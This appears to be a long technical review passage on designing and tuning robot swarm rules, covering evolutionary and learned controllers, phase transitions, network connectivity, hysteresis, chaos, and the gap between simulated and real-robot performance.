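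Every prey agent follows the same rules. It measures its distance from the nearest companion, the nearest predator and the centre of the square. Each of these three distances contributes to the agent's movement towards or away from each of the three, which makes nine contributions. Three numbers describe each contribution, so the software has to find 27 numbers.

Ewert and colleagues kept the search small by letting each sensor act separately. A conventional rule table needs an entry for every combination of readings, so six sensors with five levels each would require 5⁶, or 15,625, entries. Giving each sensor its own list reduces this to 6 × 5, or 30, but the designer loses some fine control over how an agent responds to particular combinations of readings.

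In one version of the game, the prey evolved to sacrifice their members one at a time. A single prey agent drew the predators into a long chase while the others moved to safety. When the predators caught it, another took its place. All the prey were identical and no rule specified which to sacrifice, so the role went to whichever agent was in the right position.

The behaviour scored well because losing one agent late in the game lowered the score by less than the longer survival of many agents raised it. If the agents represent cheap, interchangeable robots, a designer might accept this. If one of them carries the group's only radio, or represents a person, the same behaviour is a serious failure. The score is the same in each case because it counts only how many agents are alive.

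The result also depended on the simulated predators' speed. In this version they slowed down as they approached their prey, so a prey agent could stay just in front of one for a long time. When Ewert and colleagues gave the predators a constant speed, the prey gathered in the centre and scattered when attacked, and the sacrifices became less marked. Evolved rules can exploit any unrealistic feature of a simulation if doing so raises the score.

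Alternatively, a person can judge the patterns. Bonabeau and colleagues describe software by Funes and Orme, of the company Icosystem, that does this for the game with players A and B. Each agent follows one of the game's two rules and reacts to two other agents specified in a list. The screen shows six groups with different combinations. The user clicks on the most interesting group, and the software keeps it and replaces the other five with groups that use altered or recombined versions of its rules.

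In this way the users found a pattern they called the "Chinese streamer", a rotating shape with a handle and trailing ribbons. It formed from any starting arrangement, and a group of people who followed the same rules reproduced it. The rules are easy to read, but nobody would be likely to guess the pattern from them.

A human judge does not have to put an intention into numbers, but sees only what happens on the screen. Bonabeau and colleagues describe army ants that raid very efficiently by laying and following trails. If rain cuts a column off from the rest, the same behaviour can make the ants follow one another in a circle until they die. Observers in Guyana recorded a circle 1,200 feet in circumference that lasted two days. A judge choosing between patterns from ordinary trials would probably approve the ants' rules without seeing this happen.

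### Evolving the rule as well as its numbers

CMA-ES changed the numbers in a rule that the researchers had written, but engineers can also let software evolve the rule itself. In *Learning NEAT Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, Rajbhandari and Sofge (2023) used neural networks, which turn sensor readings into movements through layers of weighted connections. Their method, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), changes the weights and can also add connections and nodes during the search.

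Each simulated robot in a group carried a copy of the same network. The group ran for 60 seconds and received one score. The software then bred the next generation from the highest-scoring networks. After 50 generations, Rajbhandari and Sofge compared the best network with a simple rule they had written by hand for the same task. The table gives the average scores over 60 trials; higher is better.

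| Simulated task | Evolved network | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading out (blimps) | 2.53 | 2.62 |
| Spreading out (wheeled robots) | 2.09 | 1.87 |
| Crossing a wall (blimps that sense distance to neighbours) | 16.70 | 12.13 |
| Crossing a wall (blimps that count neighbours) | 16.72 | 15.33 |
| Surrounding a target | −2.21 | −1.24 |

The hand-written rules won two of the five comparisons, even though they were very simple. For spreading out, each robot just moved away from its closest neighbours. The results support Rajbhandari and Sofge's more modest claim, that evolved behaviour is comparable to hand-designed behaviour. They do not support the paper's other claim, that evolution greatly outperformed the hand-written rule at spreading out, because the hand-written rule did better with the blimps. All the tests took place in simulation.

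The wall-crossing task shows how carefully a score may need to be designed. The wall was 3 metres high, higher than the blimps normally fly. Each blimp measures its height by ultrasound, so when another blimp is underneath, it measures the distance to that blimp instead of the floor, and rises. In a stack of three, the top blimp can rise high enough to cross the wall. Rajbhandari and Sofge wanted the blimps to gather and climb in this way, but the score counted only how many ended up on the other side.

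With a wide ultrasound beam, a blimp next to the wall would have detected the wall itself and climbed over alone. Every blimp could then have crossed without cooperating, and the score would have been just as high. Rajbhandari and Sofge noticed this and had to narrow the simulated sensor's beam, because the score did not measure the cooperation they wanted.

A designer can learn very little from reading an evolved network, because its weights have no separate meanings and changing one may alter the response to many situations. Rajbhandari and Sofge worked out what their networks did by watching the robots. The wheeled ones spun in circles and reversed whenever they detected another robot in front. To increase the distance between robots, a designer would have to change the score and repeat the search, whereas a hand-written spacing rule sets that distance with a single number.

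### Assembling rules from tested parts

AutoMoDe, a method by Francesca and colleagues, searches for robot programs automatically but builds them only from parts that people have already written. Rajbhandari and Sofge describe these programs as finite-state machines. The robot is always in one of a few states, each a ready-made behaviour, and switches between them based on what it observes in its surroundings.

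For example, a robot might explore until it detects three neighbours, then stop, and start exploring again if fewer than two remain. Engineers first write and test the exploring and stopping behaviours. A search then finds rules for switching between them that make the whole group do what the designer wants.

AutoMoDe compares the candidates using a procedure called F-race. It tests every candidate in a few trials, drops each one as soon as a statistical test shows that it is worse than the best ones, and spends the remaining trials on the survivors. This saves time in swarm design, where chance affects results so much that engineers can learn little from a single run. In their first paper on AutoMoDe, Francesca and colleagues used it to make robots gather in one place.

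The result is much easier to inspect than a neural network. An engineer can draw it as a diagram, test each behaviour separately, remove a transition, or raise the number of neighbours needed to make a robot stop. However, the search can only produce movements that the ready-made parts allow.

Building a controller from readable parts does not correct a badly chosen score. Gathering is a common test for automatic design, and Rajbhandari and Sofge recount that Trianni and colleagues evolved this behaviour in 2003 using a score based on the robots' mean distance from the centre of the group. By that measure, a group that blocks a doorway does as well as one that gathers in an open space. An engineer who noticed the problem could add a "leave the doorway" behaviour and a transition to it in a finite-state machine, but would have to change the score and run a new search to fix an evolved network.

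### Calculating the settings

For some simple groups, designers can calculate suitable settings directly. Spears and colleagues, for example, derived a formula for the force at which clusters break up. Vega and colleagues derived another for agents that circle a common centre, using the one-sensor agent from their sweeps.

Suppose N agents are evenly spaced round a circle, each heading along it. Lines from two neighbouring agents to the centre form an angle of 360°/N. If the neighbours are a distance γ apart, half of the triangle between them and the centre has a side of γ/2 opposite an angle of 180°/N. The radius of the circle is therefore

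R = γ / (2 sin(180°/N))

Vega and colleagues set γ equal to the sensor's range and the sensor's angle of view to 360°/N, so each agent has the next one exactly at the edge of its view. They also require that the circle an agent makes by turning continuously be no larger than R. For an agent with speed v and turning rate ω, that circle has a radius of v/ω.

The formula also works in reverse, as the inverse problem requires, so a designer can calculate suitable settings without running a simulation. Suppose a designer wants 12 robots to move in a circle with a radius of 3 metres. The sensor needs an angle of 360°/12, or 30°, and a range of 2 × 3 × sin 15°, or about 1.55 metres. Any speed v and turning rate ω will work as long as v/ω is at most 3 metres, so a robot that moves at 0.3 metres per second must turn at least 0.1 radians (about 6°) per second.

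The guarantee is only that agents already in a perfect circle will stay in one if nothing disturbs them, not that they will form one from any starting position. In simulation they often did form one, but near the limit of the permitted values some groups eventually fell into disorder. Other settings can also produce circles, so the formula finds only some of the solutions.

Vega and colleagues tested up to 11 small ground robots with a fixed viewing angle of 12°. Their simulations predicted that good circles would need at least nine robots, and the tests confirmed this. But at that angle the formula applies only with 30 robots (360/12), more than they had. The experiment therefore supports the phase diagram from the simulations but does not test the formula on physical machines.

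Calculated settings are the easiest to understand, because the equation shows how each number affects the result. If the circle has to be larger, for example, the equation gives the required sensor range. There is no score to exploit, but the equation describes only the shape that someone chose to analyse. A circle of 12 robots round a building may fit it perfectly and still be useless if all the sensors point along the circle instead of towards the building.

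### Learned policies

In reinforcement learning, software improves a robot's behaviour through trial and error. The robot acts and receives a reward, and the software adjusts the robot's neural network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The resulting network is called a policy. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a whole group this way, usually in simulation.

Unlike the evolutionary methods, reinforcement learning can use every time step of a run as a training example. Rajbhandari and Sofge still preferred evolution. They argue that reinforcement learning would require someone to score every action of each robot by how much it helped the group, whereas evolution needs only one score for the whole run. This overstates the difference, because designers can also give a learning group one shared reward. The software then has to work out which robots' actions earned that reward,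 which gets harder as the group grows.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, make two other criticisms of ordinary learned policies. Such a policy may do well in the surroundings it was trained for, but it is not guaranteed to work with a different layout or density of robots. It also offers little explanation of why the group changes from one behaviour to another.

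Their alternative, PhySwarm, does not let the network choose a robot's movements directly. The network sets a few physical parameters, and fixed equations turn these into movement:

velocity = weighted sum of directions − (D / local density) × density gradient

Designers list the directions for each task, such as towards a goal, away from an obstacle or along a trail. The network sets the weights, which cannot be negative and always add up to 1. The density gradient points towards the more crowded side, so the minus sign moves robots away from crowds, and D sets how strongly.

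The network also sets the rates at which robots switch between phases such as searching and carrying. If the rate is 0.5 per second and the conditions for switching are fully met, a robot has about a 5 per cent chance of switching in a tenth of a second. Designers fix the lowest and highest values of D, the highest switching rate, and which switches are possible.

Jin and colleagues trained PhySwarm on three tasks: collecting food, moving in formation through a narrow corridor, and search and rescue. In the food task, the network began with a high D and weak directions, so the robots spread out. Once a robot had picked up food, the network shifted weight to the direction of the nest. In simulation, PhySwarm delivered more food than a hand-written finite-state machine and kept a better formation than a controller based on artificial forces. It also outperformed versions of itself with fixed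 parameters, which is evidence that changing the parameters during a task helps. The researchers checked the main patterns on small e-puck robots.

These comparisons do not include a policy learned without the physical equations, so they do not show whether the equations make a swarm more reliable. Jin and colleagues say the method may become less dependable in small or widely scattered groups, where there are too few robots to estimate the density well.

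PhySwarm is much easier for a human to interpret than an ordinary policy. An engineer can plot the weights over time and see, for example, that a robot is heading mainly for the nest, although the plot does not show why the network produced those weights. The engineer can also lower the limit on D or forbid a switch, but a network trained under the old limits must then be tested again under the new ones.

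During training, the software adds a penalty when the group's density or a robot's movement departs from the physical equations. A swarm can follow these equations perfectly and still do something its designers did not want. If the reward counted only food delivered, for instance, all the robots might crowd round the nearest source and leave the other sources untouched.

### Rules written by language models

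Engineers can also use large language models, which are trained on text and can write software, to approach the inverse problem. A designer describes the desired group behaviour in ordinary words, and the model writes a program for each robot. Other software can run that program in a simulation and return the errors and results to the model for another attempt.

The model writes ordinary code, so an engineer can read it, change a distance or delete a line. This is an advantage over a neural network, but a short, tidy program may look correct and still produce an unexpected pattern when a hundred robots run it, as the game with players A and B shows. The model can also choose a plausible number for a parameter without evidence that it suits the robots. Engineers can let the model write the structure of the rule and find the numbers with a sweep or an evolutionary search.

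The written description partly replaces the score, and it can be incomplete in the same way. "Spread out and search the field" leaves open whether robots may lose contact with one another, how close they may come to a person, and when they should stop. The model must fill these gaps with assumptions. A careful reader may find them in the code, but only by looking for something the request left out. If the model also writes the test that decides whether the program works, the same omission can appear in both, and the program will pass.

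## Why can a small change alter the whole swarm?

Searches for good settings need so many simulations partly because the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to its effect. In Spears and colleagues' simulated formation, for example, the clusters hardly changed as the force constant fell, and then broke up over a narrow range of values. The coupling between such agents is nonlinear, meaning that the response is not proportional to the cause, so a designer cannot measure the effect of a small change and multiply to find the effect of a larger one.

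A small change can push feedback between robots past a threshold, or split the network of robots in contact. It can also move the swarm into a new state that persists after the setting returns to its old value. Tiny differences in starting positions can grow until the robots end up in quite different places.

### Feedback with a threshold

Suppose a very large group of robots has to agree on going left or right, and each robot can see what all the others are doing. Let m be the share going right minus the share going left, so 0 is an even split and 1 means that all of them go right. The robots choose again in every round. Each tends to follow the majority but sometimes makes a random error, and K sets how strongly the majority counts compared with the errors. After each round,

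new m = tanh(K × old m)

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is almost a straight line for small numbers and levels off at 1, which represents full agreement among the robots. The group settles when m stops changing, which happens when m = tanh(Km).

While the majority m is small, each round multiplies it by roughly K. If K is 0.95, a chance majority of 0.10 shrinks to about 0.095, then 0.090, and eventually disappears. If K is 1.05, the same majority grows, and more robots join it as it gets larger, until the curve levels off.

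Raising K from 0.85 to 0.95 leaves agreement at 0. Raising it to 1.05 increases agreement to about 0.37, with 69 per cent of the robots on one side, and raising it to 1.15 increases agreement to about 0.59, with 80 per cent on one side. Each step changes every robot's rule by the same amount, but a designer who had tested only the first step would have concluded that K did not matter.

The effect is greatest just past the threshold. Raising K from 1.00 to 1.01 increases agreement from 0 to about 0.17, while raising K from 1.14 to 1.15 adds less than 0.02.

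The alignment model also has a threshold. In *Novel Type of Phase Transition in a System of Self-Driven Particles*, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues gradually lowered the noise in simulated groups of up to 10,000 agents. At high noise the headings cancelled out. Below a critical value the agents began to move in a common direction, a change physicists call a phase transition. At one density, the researchers estimated the critical noise for an infinitely large group at 2.9 radians, which allows each agent to err by up to 83 degrees to either side.

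Just below the critical value, order grew in proportion to the distance from that value raised to the power 0.45 ± 0.07. In the left-or-right model, the corresponding power is 0.5. Both powers are less than 1, so both curves are steepest at the threshold.

### Does order jump or grow?

Vicsek and colleagues concluded that order grows continuously from zero as the noise falls. Grégoire and Chaté disputed this in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* (2004), reporting that order always appears with a jump and had seemed to grow smoothly only because the earlier simulations were too small. In *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion* (2007), Chaté and others defended this finding against two challenges.

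Group size is central to their case. *Collective motion* (2010), a review by Vicsek and Zafeiris, reports that Chaté and colleagues found a "crossover" size beyond which the jump appears whatever the agents' speed. In smaller groups, the change can look continuous in the same model.

Most of these simulations join opposite edges of the area, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Results in *On the Emergence of Collective Order in Swarming Systems* (Aldana, Larralde and Vázquez, 2009) indicated that this artificial arrangement may produce the jump in collective order.

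A third explanation is based on where errors arise. A robot may work out the average heading of its neighbours correctly and then steer badly, or it may misread each neighbour before averaging. *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models* reports that the type of transition depends crucially on how this noise enters. Ginelli (2015), in *The Physics of the Vicsek Model*, disagrees for very large groups, and accepts only that smaller groups may behave slightly differently under the two kinds of noise. The first paper analysed network models related to flocks, and Ginelli warns that simplified models in which motion no longer determines who interacts with whom are an unsafe guide to moving flocks.

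Later work has tended to support a sudden jump to collective motion. *Fluctuation-Induced First Order Transition to Collective Motion* (2024) gives theoretical reasons to expect one even when agents follow a set of nearest neighbours instead of everyone within a fixed distance. The simulations were less clear. When agents followed a fixed number of nearest neighbours, dense bands of agents travelled across the space as order emerged, which usually indicates a jump. When neighbours were defined by adjoining territories, no bands appeared, perhaps because the simulated groups were too small.

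The dispute concerns the limit of infinitely large groups, and Ginelli reports that leading simulations now use millions of agents. In a swarm of a hundred robots, order is more likely to change steeply than to jump. Order is also hard to measure near the transition, because even random headings do not cancel exactly. They typically produce an order of about 1 divided by the square root of the number of agents, or 0.1 for 100 robots and 0.2 for 25. An operator who measures 0.2 in a swarm of 25 therefore cannot tell whether flocking has begun. Whichever side of the dispute is right, a small increase in noise near the critical value can destroy most of the group's order.

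### When the network falls apart

Feedback can spread only between robots that sense or hear one another. The pattern of these links is the swarm's connectivity, and it has a threshold of its own. If robots are scattered at random, the average number of neighbours within range is

neighbours = number of other robots × π × range² ÷ area

With 100 robots in a square kilometre, each has about 3.1 neighbours within a range of 100 metres, 4.5 within 120 metres and 7.0 within 150 metres. The number of neighbours grows with the square of the range, so increasing the range by half more than doubles the number of neighbours.

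In the mathematics of random networks, the critical average is about 4.5 neighbours. The robots form many small groups that cannot pass messages to one another until the average exceeds this number, when one group contains a large share of the swarm and a message can travel from neighbour to neighbour across the whole area. Extending the range from 110 to 130 metres therefore changes what the swarm can do far more than extending it from 50 to 70.

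These figures ignore the edges of the area. A robot at the edge has only about half as many neighbours, so a real swarm needs a somewhat longer range. With only 100 robots, the change is also gradual, and some random layouts connect at a shorter range than others. Even when one large group forms, it does not include every robot. On average, about four of the 100 robots have no neighbour at a range of 100 metres, and about one is still alone at 120 metres.

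Losing robots has the same effect as shortening their range. With a range of 150 metres, the swarm falls to the critical average number of neighbours after losing about 35 of its 100 robots, if the rest stay scattered over the same area. After the first 20 losses, the remaining robots still have an average of 5.6 neighbours each, so the swarm may seem to tolerate losses well until it is close to breaking up.

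Robots that move can partly escape this limit. Vicsek and colleagues estimated the critical noise from simulations in which each agent would have averaged only 1.3 neighbours if the agents were evenly scattered, far below 4.5. The group could still align because the agents kept meeting new neighbours and passing their heading on. The researchers suggested that this mixing gives each agent a longer effective range. Neighbours influence where an agent goes, which in turn determines its next neighbours.

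The figure of 4.5 is therefore a threshold for getting a message across the swarm at one moment. Slow agreement may need fewer links, because robots can carry a heading from group to group. An urgent warning, however, has to travel over the links that exist when a robot sends it.

### Why restoring a setting may not restore the behaviour

A group can also respond differently to the same parameter setting depending on what it was doing before, an effect called hysteresis. In 2002 the biologist Iain Couzin and colleagues demonstrated it in a simulation of animal groups. The agents follow rules like those of boids, moving away from neighbours that are too close, aligning with those in a middle zone and moving towards those further out.

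When Couzin and colleagues gradually widened the middle zone, a disordered cluster turned into a rotating ring and then into a flock travelling in one direction. When they narrowed the zone again, the group took a different form at some widths than it had while the zone was widening. They called this collective memory, although no individual agent remembered anything. An aligned group can stay aligned at a width too narrow to align a disordered one, because each agent already has aligned neighbours to copy.

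The left-or-right model can produce the same effect. Suppose every robot's rule includes a preference h for going right, so that the group settles when m = tanh(Km + h), and K is 1.5. Suppose also that 93 per cent of the robots are going left when h is 0. If a designer raises h to 0.20, about 82 per cent still go left. At 0.22 the group reverses direction, and 96 per cent go right.

If the designer sets h back to 0, 93 per cent of the robots keep going right. To turn them round, the designer has to give them a leftward preference stronger than about 0.21. Between those two limits, an operator cannot tell from h alone which way the swarm is going, and has to observe it or know its history.

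*AI, Robots, and Swarms*, Ilachinski's 2017 report for CNA, describes "metastable" states, which are closely related to hysteresis. A group in such a state recovers from small disturbances, but a larger one can change it completely. Medeiros and Feudel's simulated groups fit that description, since a single push could switch them from circling to travelling. Ilachinski concludes that modellers have to start simulations from as many different configurations as possible, because one run may reveal only one of several stable states.

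A designer can detect hysteresis by sweeping the parameter up and then back down without resetting the agents between steps. Where the two curves differ, the swarm's behaviour depends on its history as well as the current setting. In physics, transitions with a jump usually show such a gap and continuous ones do not, so the argument over which kind the alignment model has affects whether designers should expect hysteresis.

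### Small differences in the starting positions

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starts lead to very different results even without random noise. The gap between them grows exponentially at first:

gap after time t = initial gap × e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast a small difference grows, and a positive value indicates chaos. If λ is 0.1 per second and two simulated flocks start with a 1-centimetre difference in the position of one agent, the gap doubles about every 7 seconds and reaches 10 metres after 69 seconds. Measuring the starting position ten times more accurately delays the 10-metre gap by only 23 seconds.

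*Application of Chaos Measures to a Simplified Boids Flocking Model* (Harvey, Merrick and Abbass, 2015) tested a simplified version of boids and two degraded versions of it. All three flocked, according to standard measures of grouping and order. The study then tested for chaos by measuring information flow, complexity and sensitivity to starting conditions, both separately and as a single combined score. The simplified version and one of the degraded versions were chaotic.

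The other degraded version flocked without showing chaos on these measures, so a group can apparently be organised without this kind of sensitivity. Chaos and flocking can also occur together. A gap cannot keep growing exponentially forever in a group that stays together, because two positions in a flock 50 metres across can be at most 50 metres apart. A chaotic flock may therefore remain a flock even though nobody can predict which agent will be at the front.

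*Lyapunov exponent in the Vicsek model* reports chaotic behaviour in the model's disordered phase, based on calculations for up to a million agents. The researchers first had to smooth the model, because a neighbour that suddenly enters or leaves an agent's radius disrupts the calculation. Boids, by contrast, can be chaotic while they flock, so a result from one model does not establish whether a particular robot swarm will be chaotic.

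### Is the edge of chaos the best setting?

Some complexity researchers believe that systems work best at the boundary between order and chaos. Ilachinski, drawing on the biologist Stuart Kauffman, explains this in terms of information. If distant parts of a system hardly affect one another, information does not travel. If they affect one another too strongly, they copy each other or noise obscures the pattern. Information can travel far and still last only near the boundary. Ilachinski describes systems at this "edge of chaos" as optimised "in some sense" for adapting and processing information.

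The idea does not fit flocks well. In Ilachinski's account, the parts of an ordered system are nearly independent, like grid cells that have stopped changing. But the members of an ordered flock all head the same way because they influence one another strongly.

The left-or-right model can show what is special about a threshold. For four values of K, the table gives the settled agreement, the change in m per unit of a very small, steady push, and the number of rounds a small disturbance takes to halve.

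| K | Agreement | Response to a push | Rounds to halve a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 6.7 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| 1.05 | 0.37 | 9.1 | 7 |
| 1.15 | 0.59 | 2.6 | 2 |

The group is most responsive near the threshold, K = 1, but it also settles most slowly there and magnifies an unwanted push as much as a useful one. Vicsek and colleagues encountered both problems in their model, where slow convergence and large fluctuations made the results less certain near the transition. High responsiveness might help a swarm notice a faint signal, but it would make it harder for the swarm to hold a formation.

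Researchers have measured chaos near transitions. For example, Carpio and Bonilla (2022) described a model of insect swarms held together by a pull towards a central point. For suitable noise and a weak pull, the model has a phase transition, and the swarm is chaotic on the critical line. This result concerns how the agents move. To show at what distance from the transition a swarm performs best, researchers would have to vary that distance and measure how well the swarm does a particular job at each setting.

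Engineers have generally avoided operating swarms at the critical boundary. Spears and colleagues recommended force constants on either side of the critical value, not at it. Vásárhelyi and colleagues' search for drone settings produced well-aligned flocks, but its score rewarded alignment and so favoured that result. The boundary can be measured in robot swarms, but the claim that they operate best there has not been established.

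### Can anyone predict what a change will do?

Ilachinski writes that there is an "irreducible uncertainty" in how any change to a rule or parameter, however small, will affect the whole swarm. In his view, systems with tight, nonlinear coupling have behaviours that nobody can predict from the local rules without testing every possibility.

Part of his argument comes from *Normal Accidents*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow. The book argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. One of Perrow's examples is an airliner that crashed in Chicago in 1979. When an engine and its mount broke away, slats on the left wing retracted and two warning systems failed. Investigators found that a qualified crew could have coped with any one of these problems, but not with all of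 them at a critical moment in the flight.

Ilachinski puts autonomous weapon systems in Perrow's most accident-prone class. But Perrow claims only that surprises will happen over a long enough period, not that the effect of every change is uncertain. A swarm with only local rules also has some of the slack that Perrow considers protective, since the other robots can continue when one fails. The amount of slack depends on the swarm's settings, because near a threshold a local disturbance can spread to the whole group.

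Ilachinski's other argument concerns cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change according to their neighbours. One of these, rule 110, uses a single row of cells that are either on or off. A cell will be off at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are off. Otherwise it will be on.

Despite this simplicity, rule 110 can carry out any computer program given the right starting row. Computer scientists have proved that no method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, so no shortcut can predict what every starting row of rule 110 will eventually do.

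The proof about rule 110 is sound, but it covers all possible starting rows over unlimited time. Particular cases can be easy to predict, since a row with every cell off stays off forever. A designer who wants to know what 100 robots will do in the next ten minutes can simulate those ten minutes. The proof also doesn't apply to flocking rules unless someone shows that they too can carry out any program.

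Ilachinski's claim does not hold for every change. In Spears and colleagues' model, raising the force constant has no effect once the force has reached its limit, and their formula closely predicted where clusters would break up. His claim is more convincing for a deployed swarm whose operator has incomplete information about the robots and their surroundings, although better information would reduce some of the uncertainty.

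A year earlier, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, was more cautious. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) called it "difficult" to predict collective behaviour from individual rules. The board noted that the same rules can produce very different behaviour in different surroundings, and that it would be hard to know beforehand whether a swarm's adaptations would help or harm a mission. It also recommended a yearly competition in which simulation results would decide who went on to live trials, which would make little sense if simulations could not predict anything. Neither the board nor Ilachinski presents an experiment measuring how unpredictable swarms are, but the board's wording fits the published models better.

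Jochen Fromm, a computer scientist, offers a more optimistic view. Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, distinguishes four types of emergence according to the feedback in the system:

- **Nominal emergence** has no feedback from the whole to its parts. The function of a clock is an example, and it is predictable.
- **Weak emergence** has such feedback. A flock forms from the movements of its members and then influences how they move. It is predictable in principle, but not in every detail.
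- **Multiple emergence** combines several kinds of feedback, as in a stock market. It is chaotic or unpredictable.
- **Strong emergence** produces something that is not predictable even in principle from the laws that govern the parts.

Fromm places flocks and ant trails in the second type. By "predictable in principle" he means that the group's behaviour can be derived from the rules by simulating it. Ilachinski also accepts that simulation can do this, and denies only that there is a general shortcut to the result. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether running a simulation counts as prediction.

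Fromm divides weak emergence into a stable form, where feedback dampens disturbances, and an unstable form, where imitation amplifies them. Alignment is a kind of imitation, so changing its strength could move a swarm from one form to the other. Robots that learn during an operation come closer to the third type in Fromm's classification. The classification is based on argument, and a swarm's type does not guarantee how it will behave.

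*What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) describes more exactly when a summary of a system can be used to predict its behaviour. In the simplest type of emergence, many detailed states correspond to one summary, and calculating forward from that summary gives the same result as following every detail and summarising at the end. The paper also distinguishes simple links between details and summary from those too complex to compress.

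The left-or-right model passes this test because the present value of m is enough to calculate the next one. A flock's average heading alone is not enough, because two flocks with the same average will develop differently if one is tightly packed and the other is nearly broken up. A useful forecast also needs the density, the noise and perhaps the group's recent history.

Such group quantities can often be forecast even when one robot's path cannot. Vicsek and colleagues estimated order near the transition from five runs with different random starts. The agents' paths differed between runs, but the statistical error in the order was only about 5 per cent, even in groups of 4,000 and 10,000, where fluctuations were large. At other noise levels, the error was smaller than the symbols on their graph.

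An average over many runs can be misleading when a group has more than one stable state. If half the runs end with agents circling, where the order is 0, and half with agents travelling together, where it is 1, the average order is 0.5, which no run produced. A designer needs to know the probability of each outcome and the conditions that lead to it.

A swarm's rules sometimes leave open the group property that an operator most wants to control. Ginelli notes that in the ordered phase of the Vicsek model every common direction is equally likely, and random fluctuations determine which one the group takes. A designer can predict that nearly all the agents will head the same way. To make them head north, the designer has to add something that distinguishes north from other directions, such as a compass bearing or a pull towards a target.

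## What goes wrong when tuned rules run on real robots?

A simulated compass can point exactly north, but a real robot's compass has errors, and so do its motors, distance sensors and radios. Engineers call the difference between a design's performance in simulation and on physical robots the reality gap. The gap is much wider for some designs than for others, so the design that scores best in simulation does not always perform best on physical robots.

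### From simulation to 20 real robots

Much of the controlled evidence comes from a laboratory at the Université libre de Bruxelles. Researchers there developed AutoMoDe, which assembles robot programs from ready-made behaviours, and compared it with EvoStick, an evolutionary method that tunes the weights of a neural network. Both methods use the same simulator to design programs for the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot 7 centimetres across.

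In *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* (2020), Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues ran EvoStick and two versions of AutoMoDe ten times each on two tasks, with 50,000 simulated runs for each design. They then tested every resulting program once, for two minutes, on 20 e-puck robots in a walled arena of 4.9 square metres.

In the first task, the robots had to gather on one of two black patches. EvoStick scored significantly better than both versions of AutoMoDe in simulation but significantly worse than both on the real robots. The researchers call this reversal a rank inversion. EvoStick's simulated robots followed the wall and then turned towards robots that were already on a patch. The real ones tended to stay near the wall, and those that found a patch soon left it. AutoMoDe's programs did better, but no method got the real robots to agree on one patch.

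In the second task, the robots had to travel back and forth between two "food" patches and a nest. The three methods scored similarly in simulation. All three did worse on real robots, and EvoStick's score dropped the most. Its simulated robots drove in circles that crossed a food patch and the nest, which works only if the circles are the right size. The real robots drove in much smaller circles and bunched up near the light that marked the nest.

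Developers might choose tasks that suit their own method. To avoid this, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, asked five researchers who had not worked on AutoMoDe or EvoStick to invent one task each. The five also wrote programs by hand for one another's tasks, once with complete freedom and once with only AutoMoDe's ready-made parts, and had four hours each time. Each method's program for each task was then run ten times on 20 e-pucks.

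AutoMoDe ranked significantly above EvoStick overall. In one task, the robots had to cover a white square and the edge of a black circle, and four of EvoStick's ten runs failed completely because they left the square, the edge or both without a robot. But EvoStick did better than AutoMoDe when the robots had to spread out while staying connected.

The hand-written programs also performed worse on the robots than in simulation. When the experts worked freely, their programs ranked significantly below AutoMoDe's, but when they were restricted to the ready-made parts, their programs ranked above those of every other method. Francesca and colleagues had expected the restriction to make the experts' programs worse. The experts could test their work only in simulation, so the result may not apply to designers who can test and correct their programs on real robots.

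More advanced evolutionary methods also performed much worse on real robots than in simulation. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared nine ways of evolving neural networks on five tasks, again with 20 e-pucks. The nine included NEAT and CMA-ES, the method that Vásárhelyi and colleagues used to tune their drones. In simulation, all nine did significantly better than a baseline in which robots drove straight ahead and turned by a random amount at obstacles. On the physical robots, they did only marginally better than this baseline, and the differences between them disappeared. AutoMoDe's performance dropped much less, and it outperformed all nine.

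This is consistent with the success of CMA-ES with drones, where it tuned only 11 numbers in a hand-written rule and people adjusted the result. Here it had to find at least 50 weights in a neural network, and nobody corrected them afterwards.

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, collected 1,021 programs from seven earlier studies, with their scores on real e-puck robots, and compared them in 43,520 pairs. The simulator used to design the programs picked the better one in 47 per cent of the pairs, slightly worse than chance. Always following its choice would have lost, on average, 26 per cent of the better program's real score.

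The simulator's typical prediction was off by about five times the real score for neural networks, about 32 per cent for programs built from ready-made parts, and about 28 per cent for human designs. A simulated score can therefore be a useful estimate for one kind of program and almost worthless for another.

### Overfitting or a poor simulator?

The Brussels researchers attribute these results to overfitting, in which the search settles on responses that depend on details found only in the simulator. A neural network can respond to its sensors in a great many ways, so a search has many chances to find such responses. AutoMoDe has fewer, because it can combine only six behaviours and six conditions for switching between them, with at most four states in a program.

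The random movement in Hasselmann and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation. Nobody had optimised it in the simulator, and it performed about as well on the robots as in simulation, so the simulator was reasonably faithful, at least for simple movements. Ligot and Birattari also report that performance can fall similarly when a program moves from one simulator to another. But they chose the second simulator because it reproduced the drop they had seen on robots, so this shows that overfitting can produce the effect, not that it always does.

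AutoMoDe and EvoStick also use different search procedures, which could have explained AutoMoDe's advantage. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2012) tested this in *AutoMoDe* by combining EvoStick's neural network with AutoMoDe's search procedure. The combination never did better than EvoStick, in simulation or on robots, so the search procedure was not the reason.

Another possible cause is that the simulator was inaccurate. Hasselmann and colleagues noticed that simulated robots slipped past one another and along the walls, while real ones got stuck, probably because the simulator did not model friction accurately enough. The real robots also differed slightly in their sensors and motors, so some drove in neat circles and others in squashed ones. Crowding made both problems worse. These errors are compatible with overfitting, since a flaw in the simulator harms a design only if the design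 depends on the flawed part.

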